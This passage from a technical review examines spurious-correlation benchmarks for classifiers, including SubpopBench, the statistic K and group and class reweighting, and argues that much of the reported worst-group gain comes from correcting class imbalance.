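MetaShift is the only dataset with a spurious correlation and no other mechanism. Waterbirds and CXRMultisite each have three. When Yang and colleagues compare methods, they classify each dataset by its dominant mechanism, which hides the other two in Waterbirds and CXRMultisite.

The listed mechanisms mostly match the measured values. Any cut-off on mutual information between 0.04 and 0.11 selects the four datasets listed as having a spurious correlation. But no cut-off on class entropy reproduces the class imbalance entries, because NICO++ is listed as imbalanced at 0.98 while MIMIC-CXR, at 0.97, is not. NICO++ is also an unusual case of an unseen attribute. Yang and colleagues removed every pairing of object and setting with fewer than 75 images from its training set, but all six settings still occur in training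 with other objects.

Mutual information can be low even when an association is strong, because it averages over the whole dataset. In MultiNLI, negation words appear in 16.3% of contradictions and 2.2% of entailments, according to the counts in Idrissi and colleagues. A negation word therefore shifts the odds between those two labels by a factor of 7.4, close to the factor of 8.4 by which being male shifts the odds against blond hair in CelebA. MultiNLI's mutual information is only 0.04 because 7% of its sentence pairs contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues call this spurious correlation mild because it helps a classifier on only a small part of the data. It may be mild on average, but every pair in the group "entailment with negation" contains the misleading word.

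Class imbalance also lowers mutual information. Yang and colleagues built CXRMultisite so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. With equal classes, the same percentages would give a normalised mutual information of 0.53. The published value is 0.13 because fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia.

For a table of counts with two labels and two attribute values, the odds ratio is the product of the two counts on one diagonal divided by the product of the other two. It doesn't change when a developer discards a random share of one class. The odds ratio is about 359 for Waterbirds, 81 for CXRMultisite and 15 for CelebA, whereas mutual information is almost the same for CXRMultisite and CelebA.

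### Whether a model can use the attribute

Counts are taken from the labels, so they don't show whether a model can read the attribute from the inputs. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give the example of coloured digits shown to a model in greyscale. Colour may predict the digit very well, but the model can't use it. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise would remove the problem, while replacing the birds with noise would leave the model with little but the background to go on. The mutual information would stay at 0.67 in both cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the association, but expect most of the attributes in their datasets to be easy to infer.

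*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. In experiments that varied both, nonlinear models were more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and greater depth increased this tendency. Availability therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, so it cannot be measured from counts alone.

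*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a spurious feature harms a model only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that, in most of its tests with such an easy feature, accuracy fell almost to chance once only the core feature was left. An exception was a set of Japanese characters with an added patch, where accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. It also found that a small amount of bias in training sometimes improved accuracy on a fair test set. The paper conjectures that the easy feature helps training find a better solution as long as it doesn't overpower the core feature.

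"Only" is probably too strong in that claim. If the core feature leaves some doubt about the label, an attribute can shift a prediction even when it is the harder of the two to learn. Waterbirds seems to be such a case. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that, early in training, a network learned the label defined by the background alone more slowly than the true label. The background label also had lower availability throughout, although availability rose with the strength of the correlation. Yet the background does harm, since plain grey backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points in the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. The two experiments used different networks, and the availability measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. It seems safer to assume that the harm increases gradually with ease of learning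 than that it begins at a threshold.

### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues list three things that should determine how hard a spurious correlation makes a task: how often attribute and label occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information covers only the first. To cover all three, they train the same network twice and compare the results on the worst test group:

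$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of that group, and $P$ is the probability a model gives to those labels. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the network after standard training. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network after group balancing, which weights each training example by $N/n_g$, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. A high K means $M_{\text{RW}}$ gives much more probability to the correct labels in the worst group than $M_{\text{ERM}}$ does. Bell and colleagues interpret this as difficulty caused by the spurious correlation. They introduced K to test whether similar benchmarks rank methods similarly, since published rankings often disagree.

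They checked K by altering datasets in ways that should change it:

- K rose as they strengthened the correlation between attribute and label, in both Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, except in a version with no correlation to begin with. A plain grey background had the same effect as full noise.
- Adding noise to the birds raised K, although their outlines stayed visible.
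- Randomly flipping attribute labels made K worse at detecting the correlation.

The paper also introduces two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds places the birds against urban and rural scenes and has a K of 1.32, the same as Waterbirds. In Animals vs. Plants, the label is whether a photograph shows an animal or a plant, and the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier on top of a pretrained network's features could not predict the continent better than chance, and K was only 0.22, as expected. Mutual information is identical for all three datasets, so this comparison is good evidence that K responds to something other than group sizes.

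K is also fairly stable. Its values across datasets correlated above 0.9 with the original values with other learning rates or batch sizes, and at 0.97 when group DRO replaced reweighting.

Here are the values for the eight datasets that Bell and colleagues share with the list of 12, next to two of the earlier measures:

| Dataset | K | Mutual information | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
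| CheXpert | 1.35 | <0.001 | 0.47 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | – | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

(CivilComments and MultiNLI are text datasets. Bell and colleagues used a language model for them and an image network for the rest, and they warn against comparing K across the two.)

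CelebA has the highest K, although its mutual information is a sixth of Waterbirds' and slightly below MetaShift's. Bell and colleagues conclude that CelebA is difficult mainly because of spurious correlations. The difference in K between CelebA and MetaShift could come from how easily a network learns each attribute and label, but MetaShift's classes are also nearly equal in size, unlike CelebA's.

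### Class imbalance can raise K too

Group balancing also balances the classes when each class has the same number of groups, so a high K could arise because the model relies less on the attribute or because it favors the common class less. This is an inference from Bell and colleagues' formula and the published figures, and they do not draw it themselves.

CheXpert is the clearest case. Its labels and attributes are almost independent, with a normalised mutual information below 0.001, so race and sex are practically no help in predicting the label. Yet its K of 1.35 is slightly higher than Waterbirds'. CheXpert does have class imbalance, with about 90% of its images in one class.

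A short calculation shows that this imbalance could produce such a K without any attribute. Suppose an image from the rare class looks $L$ times as likely under the rare class as under the common one. A model that reproduces the training probabilities gives the right label a probability of $L/(L+9)$, since the classes stand at 9 to 1. A model trained with equal class weights gives it $L/(L+1)$. The contribution to K is the logarithm of the ratio:

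$$\ln \frac{L+9}{L+1}.$$

This is 1.61 for an image that fits both classes equally well ($L = 1$), 0.59 at $L = 9$ and 0.08 at $L = 100$. A value of 1.35 corresponds to $L \approx 1.8$, meaning a hard image with weak evidence for the right label. (The calculation assumes natural logarithms, an average over images, and networks that estimate probabilities accurately, which real networks often don't.)

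Training results support the same conclusion. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% on CheXpert. Reweighting by class, with no information about race or sex, raised it to 73.7%. The best result Bell and colleagues report for this dataset, with race and sex available, is 75.1%. Knowing the groups thus added little beyond class reweighting, although the last two figures come from different experiments.

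In the table above, K also follows class entropy more closely than it follows mutual information. All four datasets with class entropy below 0.8 have K of at least 1, and all four with class entropy above 0.95 have K below 0.2. Eight datasets are too few to confirm this pattern, and Waterbirds and CelebA also have real spurious correlations.

Animals vs. Plants has a K of only 0.22, even though its classes are as unequal as those of Waterbirds. This is consistent with the class-imbalance explanation, because class imbalance affects predictions only when the evidence from the input is weak, and telling animals from plants is easy. With its class ratio of 3.3 to 1, the same calculation gives 0.21 at $L = 9$. The test that could separate the two explanations is to change the class proportions in a hard task while leaving the attribute unrelated to the label, but none of the sanity checks did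 this.

A third network would help. If $M_{\text{C}}$ is the same network trained with weights that equalise only the classes, K splits exactly into two parts:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{C}})} + \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{C}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

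The first part is what balancing the groups adds, and the second is the gain from equal classes. If class imbalance is the explanation for CheXpert, the first part should be close to zero there. The first part still does not measure only spurious correlation, because group weights also increase the influence of rare attribute values. Another option is to equalise the classes before measuring anything. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), a study of small training subsets from 10 datasets, does this by drawing equal shares from each class as far as the data allow.

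Low values of K also need care. A negative K means that the reweighted network did worse than the standard one on the worst group, which can happen because reweighting is a poor fix for that dataset. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling all groups equally lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Accuracy on the worst group could evidently be improved, so a K of −0.15 doesn't show that negation words are harmless. Bell and colleagues' check with group DRO counts somewhat against this explanation, but one dataset could still differ even if the correlation across all of them is high. In NICO++, some test groups have no training examples to reweight.

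### Attributes without labels

All of these measures require a labelled attribute. ImageNetBG was designed to test how far models rely on backgrounds, but it has no background labels. Methods that need groups use its nine classes instead, which are all the same size. If K also uses the classes as groups, every training example has the same weight, the two networks differ only by chance, and K must be near zero. The published value of −0.01 would then provide no evidence about backgrounds.

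Labels for the wrong attribute can be just as uninformative. Yang and colleagues used race and sex as the attributes for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. *SpurCon* (2026) instead treats the presence of support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, as the spurious attribute in a large collection of chest X-rays. Within each class of its training data, the two groups are split roughly 98 to 2. A mutual information near zero for race and sex cannot rule out a shortcut of this kind. Label errors matter too, and Yang and colleagues did not consider mislabelled data or several spurious attributes at once.

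Some methods need fewer labels. *SpurCon* estimates the attribute for its training images from a few labelled examples, though someone must still name the attribute first. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures the information about the label that only the background carries, without hours of classifier training. But a developer must first say which part of the input is core and which is spurious, and small changes to the dataset can change the result greatly.

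*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* needs no attribute labels. After training, it applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and selects those whose predicted label flips, since predictions for memorised exceptions should be more fragile than predictions based on a shared rule. Rebalancing Waterbirds with these images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. However, a list of fragile images can't by itself separate the mechanisms, because an image might be fragile because its background is misleading, its class is rare, or the bird is hard to see.

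*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to recover the attribute itself. It analyses how a model's weights change during further training on a new dataset, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the main direction of change reveals the spurious factor. These assumptions fail if the factor is naturally correlated with the task. A person who knows the subject still has to inspect the directions and decide whether each one is spurious. For example, the training data can show that a model uses hospital equipment to predict disease, but not whether that association will hold at another hospital.

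## Which methods help which mechanism in the largest worst-group benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested which of a dataset's problems training methods can fix by running 20 methods on their 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models in total. They concluded that existing methods consistently raise worst-group accuracy where spurious correlation or class imbalance dominates, do little for attribute imbalance, and do nothing for unseen attributes.

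The detailed results in their appendix mostly support this conclusion. The results also suggest that part of the apparent progress on spurious correlation came from correcting class imbalance, though Yang and colleagues do not draw this inference.

### How the comparison worked

The benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 19 methods with a baseline of standard training. Six, including group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR, aim to improve results for groups on which models do poorly. Nine come from research on class imbalance. These include ReSample and ReWeight, which balance the classes by sampling and by weighting, and CRT and ReWeightCRT, which do the same but only while refitting the final layer. Three try to make a network's features similar across groups. The last, Mixup, trains on blends of two examples and their labels.

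For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, chose the best one on validation data, and reran it with three random seeds. They tuned standard training the same way, so a poorly tuned baseline could not explain another method's advantage. Most image models started from a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet. The text models started from the language model BERT.

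Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in three settings:

- Attributes are known in both the training and the validation data.
- Attributes are known only in the validation data.
- Attributes are unknown in both.

Their main results come from the third setting, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. This setting has no attribute labels, so any method that needs groups uses the classes instead. Group DRO then raises the weight of whichever class has the highest loss, and DFR balances classes when it refits the last layer. The comparison with standard training excludes the three methods that align features across groups, which leaves 16.

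### Results by dataset

Three columns of the main results table differ from the appendix. The Living17 column lists average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. For standard training, the main table lists 80.4% on MIMICNotes and 50.1% on CXRMultisite, which match none of the ten measures in the appendix. The worst-group accuracies in the appendix are 24.2% and 0.0%. The table below uses the appendix values for these three datasets, and the medians and counts were calculated for this report. All accuracies are worst-group accuracies in percent, with attributes unknown.

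| Dataset | Mechanisms listed | Standard training | Median of 16 methods | Best method | Methods above standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 16 |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 12 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious, attribute, class | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 7 |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 10 |
| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 41.7 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 12 |
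| MIMICNotes | Class | 24.2 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 11 |
| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 7 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 1 |
| NICO++ | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0 | 30.9 | 38.0 | 2 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 6 |
| Living17 | Unseen | 5.7 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9 |

The correction makes the gain on MIMICNotes much larger than in the main table and removes most of the gain on CXRMultisite. The 5.4% on CXRMultisite comes from a method with an average accuracy of 9.9%, which is too low to be useful. DFR, CRT and ReWeightCRT, which all refit the final layer separately, still have the highest averages over all datasets.

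The largest gains are on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where about 90% of the examples belong to one class. The gains are not entirely consistent, since more than half of the methods did worse than standard training on CivilComments. Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 48.3%, and Learning from Failure lowered it on CheXpert from 41.7% to 13.7%. Every method beat standard training on Waterbirds, but many of the gains there were smaller than the 4.7-point spread reported for standard training.

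On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, which have attribute imbalance alone, no method gained more than half a point without attribute labels. This is weaker evidence about attribute imbalance than it seems, because balancing the classes can have little effect when they are already nearly equal. With attribute labels, group DRO reached 76.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.8% for standard training, and 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 68.9%. Existing methods could therefore improve worst-group accuracy under attribute imbalance, but they needed attribute labels to do so.

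Unseen attributes are a different case because attribute labels cannot supply the missing examples. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, and their classes are equal in size, so ReWeight scores exactly the same as standard training on both. On NICO++, only two methods beat standard training, and the scores are imprecise. The design calls for 50 test images per pairing of object and setting, but several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with all three seeds, which is impossible with 50 images. Some groups must be smaller, so one image could move the score by several points.

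The data used to pretrain a network can affect worst-group accuracy more than the training method does. Yang and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, another kind of image network, with standard training. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. On NICO++, the same change raised it from 33.3% to 50.0%, a bigger gain than any of the 16 methods achieved with the usual network. These comparisons change only the pretraining data, so they don't show which mechanism the larger collection helps with.

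### How much of the gain comes from balancing classes

ReSample, which only balances the classes, gave the best result on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%, even though 94% of the blond people are still women after class balancing. On CheXpert, which has practically no spurious correlation with race or sex, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. Correcting class imbalance probably produced the CheXpert gain and could explain much of the CelebA gain too.

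MetaShift is the natural comparison because spurious correlation is its only listed mechanism and its classes are nearly equal in size. ReSample lowered worst-group accuracy there from 82.1% to 81.0%, and the best method reached only 85.1%. This fits the argument, but it is weak evidence because MetaShift's correlation is mild, which left less room for improvement. Even with attribute labels, the best method reached only 85.9%. The worst group also seems small, since its scores move in steps of about 1.5 points, which suggests around 65 test images. The three-point gain may therefore reflect only two more images classified correctly.

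CXRMultisite, where the hospital matches the diagnosis for 90% of each class and fewer than 2% of patients have pneumonia, provides a sharper test. Two imaginary classifiers help to interpret the results. One answers "healthy" for every X-ray. The other looks only at which hospital the X-ray came from. Their scores follow from the proportions alone, and the table compares them with two trained models from the appendix:

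| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy with classes equal | Accuracy with groups equal | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 98 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Standard training | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Hospital only | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Group DRO, using classes as groups | 90.2 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 0.0 |

The trained model also closely matches the hospital-only classifier in precision, the share of "pneumonia" answers that are correct. Its precision was 13.6%, and the hospital-only classifier's would be about 13.5%. Four other methods that balance classes, including ReWeight and DFR, have nearly the same results. It looks as though balancing the classes corrected the class imbalance almost completely, so the model no longer ignored pneumonia, but left the spurious correlation in place, so it still diagnosed by hospital. Worst-group accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

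Attribute labels help to separate the two effects. ReWeight uses class weights when it has no attribute labels and group weights when it has them. Here are its worst-group accuracies, including an intermediate case in which training uses class weights but Yang and colleagues choose the model by its accuracy on validation groups:

| Dataset | Standard training | Class weights | Class weights, model chosen by group | Group weights |
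|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 59.3 | 69.9 | 72.5 |

(The last column flatters group weights somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the test set. Choosing standard training in the same way adds 8.5 points on CheXpert, 5.0 on CelebA and at most half a point on the other four.)

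Class weights account for nearly the whole gain on CheXpert but very little of it on Waterbirds, where most of the improvement appears only when the weights depend on the background. On CelebA, class weights with a well-chosen model gain 23.9 points, about three quarters of the 32.1 points that group weights gain.

This doesn't mean that class imbalance caused three quarters of CelebA's problem, because class weights also give blond men a larger share of the loss. That increases the pressure in training to recognize blond hair on men, so the network may rely less on sex even though the association between sex and hair color in the data is unchanged. The figures show only that a method can achieve most of this gain without sex labels, so the gain is poor evidence that a method can remove a spurious correlation.

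DFR is the exception among the methods without attribute labels. It reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, largely because it refits the last layer on held-out images in which the background is no longer correlated with the type of bird.

### Representation and classifier

The success of methods that refit the last layer led Yang and colleagues to study the two parts of a network separately. The representation is everything before the final layer, and turns an image or text into a list of features. The classifier is the final layer, which weighs those features to choose a label. They trained each part in three ways: normally, with balanced sampling, and with balanced weights. Then they averaged the results over the datasets with the same dominant mechanism. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, in points:

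| Dominant mechanism | Balanced representation | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

They concluded that features from standard training are good enough for spurious correlation or class imbalance, but that attribute imbalance requires better features.

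But the meaning of these numbers depends on whether groups or classes were balanced. Yang and colleagues write that they balanced groups, or classes if attributes were unavailable, but they do not specify in the appendix which applies to this table. Elsewhere they state that their results assume unknown attributes unless otherwise specified, which implies that the table shows the effect of balancing classes.

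Other results in the appendix make this reading more likely. CRT and ReWeightCRT work almost the same way as the method in the "balanced classifier" column. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, their average gains are 6.7 and 7.8 points with balanced classes, and 12.2 and 12.3 points with balanced groups. The published gain of 8.1 is closer to the class-balanced results. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, CRT loses 1.0 and 0.5 points with balanced classes but gains 3.9 and 2.1 with balanced groups, so the published 0.0 is also closer to the class-balanced results. The comparison is approximate because the averages may not cover exactly the same datasets.

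If this reading is right, the +8.1 for spurious correlation comes from refitting a classifier with classes of equal size, on datasets where the classes are mostly unequal. It would therefore not prove that refitting the last layer removes a spurious correlation. DFR's results on Waterbirds are better evidence for that.

The 1.1-point gain from balancing classes under attribute imbalance is also doubtful. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so training with balanced classes is practically the same as standard training, and any difference between the two is mostly chance. The reported spread of standard training on MultiNLI is 2.3 points. Attribute imbalance may still need better features, but this gain is not good evidence for it.

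### Choosing a model without attribute labels

Worst-group accuracy can rise and fall during training, so the result depends on when a developer stops. Researchers usually stop when worst-group accuracy on validation data is highest, which requires attribute labels. Yang and colleagues looked for a criterion that doesn't need these labels. They applied each candidate to the validation scores recorded during training, then compared the model it chose with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test set.

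The simplest criterion, stopping when the accuracy of the worst class was highest, did best. It lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on six representative datasets, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy. Over all 12 datasets, the average losses were 2.4 and 10.2 points. Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 criteria on 10 of the 12 datasets, counting one tie.

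This advantage also seems to come largely from class imbalance. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost an average of 16.4 points on the six datasets with the most unequal classes, but only 3.9 points on the other six. A model that neglects a rare class can have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. Worst-class accuracy can still be high if the model fails only on a small group within a class. On CXRMultisite, for example, the hospital-only classifier would have a worst-class accuracy of 90%.

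On CelebA, choosing a model without attribute labels can still lower worst-group accuracy substantially. Only 7% of the blond people in the test set are men, so accuracy on blond people is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men. Balanced softmax, a method that corrects a model's outputs for class frequencies, reached 83.3% when Yang and colleagues chose the model by validation groups and 69.6% when they chose by the worst class. They report an average loss of less than 2 points from giving up attribute labels in validation, but that average includes many datasets on which the choice hardly matters. The 13.7-point gap on CelebA is also larger than the 5.0 points they found for this dataset in their stopping experiment, presumably because it includes the choice of settings such as the learning rate as well as the stopping point.

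Worst-class accuracy is a sensible default for developers without attribute labels. If they are concerned about a known attribute, labelling it in a validation set is probably worth the effort.

### The trade-off with precision

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how often a model is right when it predicts a particular class, so Yang and colleagues also computed precision for each class and took the lowest value, which they call worst-case precision. Across models, worst-case precision tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. They describe this as an intrinsic trade-off and warn that it could be alarming in medical diagnosis.

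On CheXpert, class weights raise worst-group accuracy by 32 points over standard training but make the model's "healthy" labels less reliable. Healthy is the rare class, and the share of X-rays labeled healthy that really are healthy falls from 42% to 29%. The rest, about seven in ten, come from patients with some abnormality.

Another measure in the appendix helps to explain the trade-off. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random example of one class a higher score for that class than a random example of the other. It depends only on how the model ranks examples, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. The following figures are percentages, with attributes unknown:

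| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, standard training | 41.7 | 42.3 | 85.4 |
| CheXpert, class weights | 73.7 | 29.0 | 86.2 |
| MIMICNotes, standard training | 24.2 | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| MIMICNotes, class weights | 65.5 | 31.7 | 85.2 |
| CelebA, standard training | 57.6 | 76.3 | 98.4 |
| CelebA, class weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 98.5 |
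| Waterbirds, standard training | 69.1 | 60.7 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 89.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 |

On MIMICNotes, class weights raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points without improving how well the model ranked patients by risk of death. They changed its class offset, which is its overall lean towards one label, so it predicted death more often. This catches more of the deaths but also produces more false alarms. The pattern on CheXpert is nearly the same. On either dataset, a developer could probably have obtained most of the gain by changing the standard model's decision threshold.

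The trade-off is not inevitable, because on Waterbirds DFR improved worst-group accuracy, precision and AUROC together. A change of offset alone could not do that. The refitted model ranks birds better on a test set where the background carries no information about them, as one would expect if it relied less on the background. (AUROC is less informative for CelebA, whose test set hardly penalises a model for using sex.)

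### Work since 2023

Later work has refined these findings without clearly changing them. Yang and colleagues list 13 datasets instead of 12 on the benchmark's website, but they give no new results there. Most of the newer evidence comes from papers that propose their own methods.

Some research supports the emphasis on the final layer. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* replaces that layer with an ensemble of classifiers and reports often higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods across nine datasets. *ProME* (2026) separates features from the classifier during model selection. It freezes each candidate network and fits a new group-balanced classifier on top before comparing the candidates. This prevents a badly fitted last layer from hiding good features, and should stop differences in class offset from deciding the comparison. But all four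 of its test datasets pair a label with a spurious attribute, so they can't show progress on unseen attributes. One is CivilComments, for which Yang and colleagues list attribute and class imbalance but no spurious correlation.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) instead works on the representation, adding a penalty for relying on spurious cues, and reports significantly better robustness on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the −0.3 that Yang and colleagues found for balanced representations, because they tested only changing how often each class appears in training, which is a much less direct intervention than penalising the use of an attribute.

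Exact balance may not be the best target either. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned weights for individual examples did better than exact group balance. SubpopBench reports a similar result for class balance on CivilComments. Full class weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 59.3%, while milder weights, based on the square root of class frequency, raised it to 68.6%, the best result for that dataset.

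A high score on a fixed test set can also drop when the mix of examples within a group changes. Jo and colleagues changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group while keeping the labels and backgrounds the same. The PDE method had scored slightly higher than theirs on the original test set, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. SubpopBench keeps the contents of each group fixed, so it would not reveal this kind of failure.

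## Whether other large comparisons reach the same conclusion

Yang and colleagues concluded from SubpopBench that existing methods help under some shifts but not others. Three other large comparisons address the same question. Wiles and colleagues trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods, and Ye and colleagues ran 16 algorithms on seven datasets. Most recently, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods in over 100,000 models.

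None of the four found a method that is best everywhere. They disagree about whether a method that helps under one shift also helps under others. Ye and colleagues' results agree with SubpopBench, while Jeon and colleagues found that gains usually carry over. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
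|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 20 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| Datasets | 12 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Score | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Average accuracy | Average accuracy |
| Validation data | Like the training data | Mostly like the training data | Varies by dataset | Mostly like the training data |
| Networks pretrained | Yes | Only as one of the methods | Mostly | Both ways |

### The best method changes with the dataset

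Wiles and colleagues used four collections of images of simple objects (dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB), the Camelyon17 tissue images, and the iWildCam wildlife camera photographs. For each dataset they chose a label and one attribute, then changed the training set to create one shift at a time. For a spurious correlation, they kept all the images in which label and attribute matched and added a small number $N$ in which the two were unrelated. For low-data drift, they kept only $N$ of the images that had certain attribute values, and for unseen attribute values, they kept none.

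The best method differed between the shifts. CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, such as a red square as a blue one, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and simple augmentation (random crops and colour changes) did best overall, but the ranking varied by dataset. Pretraining led on the simple objects. Augmentation and DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot recover the attribute from them, led on Camelyon17. A vision transformer and a small network without convolutions led on iWildCam.

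Results also depended on which attribute was used as the label. On dSprites, methods differed in accuracy when the task was to name the shape of an object in an unseen colour, but every method was almost perfect when the task was to name the colour of an unseen shape. The effects of individual augmentations also varied unpredictably between datasets. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17, presumably because the colour of stained tissue is informative. Inverting an image's colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.

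The baseline in this comparison is stronger than standard training because it already samples rare parts of the data more often. Much of the gain in SubpopBench came from that kind of balancing. So when Wiles and colleagues report that Just Train Twice did not consistently beat their baseline, they are comparing one form of reweighting with another.

### Algorithms that win under only one kind of shift

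Ye and colleagues defined two kinds of shift and sorted their datasets by which one dominates. Four are dominated by diversity shift, in which test inputs have features absent from training. The other three are dominated by correlation shift, in which the association between a feature and the label changes. These three are a modified CelebA, the photo collection NICO, and Coloured MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits whose link between colour and label reverses at test time.

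Each algorithm got one point for every dataset on which it beat standard training by more than the latter's standard error, and lost one for every dataset on which it fell short by more than that. These five had a positive total on one kind of shift:

| Algorithm | What it does | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the features a network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
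| MMD | Makes features similar across training sources | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Makes features insensitive to image style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | Penalises unequal risk across training sources | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss | −1 | +1 |

No algorithm had a positive total under both diversity shift and correlation shift. SubpopBench would lead one to expect this pattern, but the scoring makes it look firmer than it is. The positive totals of VREx and group DRO under correlation shift come entirely from Coloured MNIST, since both were within the standard error on CelebA and NICO. MMD scored +2 under diversity shift even though its average accuracy there was 69.7%, below standard training's 70.5%. Its three wins were by 0.5 points or less, and its one loss was by 4.3 points.

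Ye and colleagues also chose models differently depending on the type of shift. For three of the four diversity-shift datasets, they used validation data from the training sources. For Coloured MNIST and CelebA, they used data from the test distribution, arguing that high accuracy on spuriously correlated data often goes with low accuracy elsewhere. Model selection could therefore explain some of the difference between the two columns.

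### Why one comparison found that gains carry over

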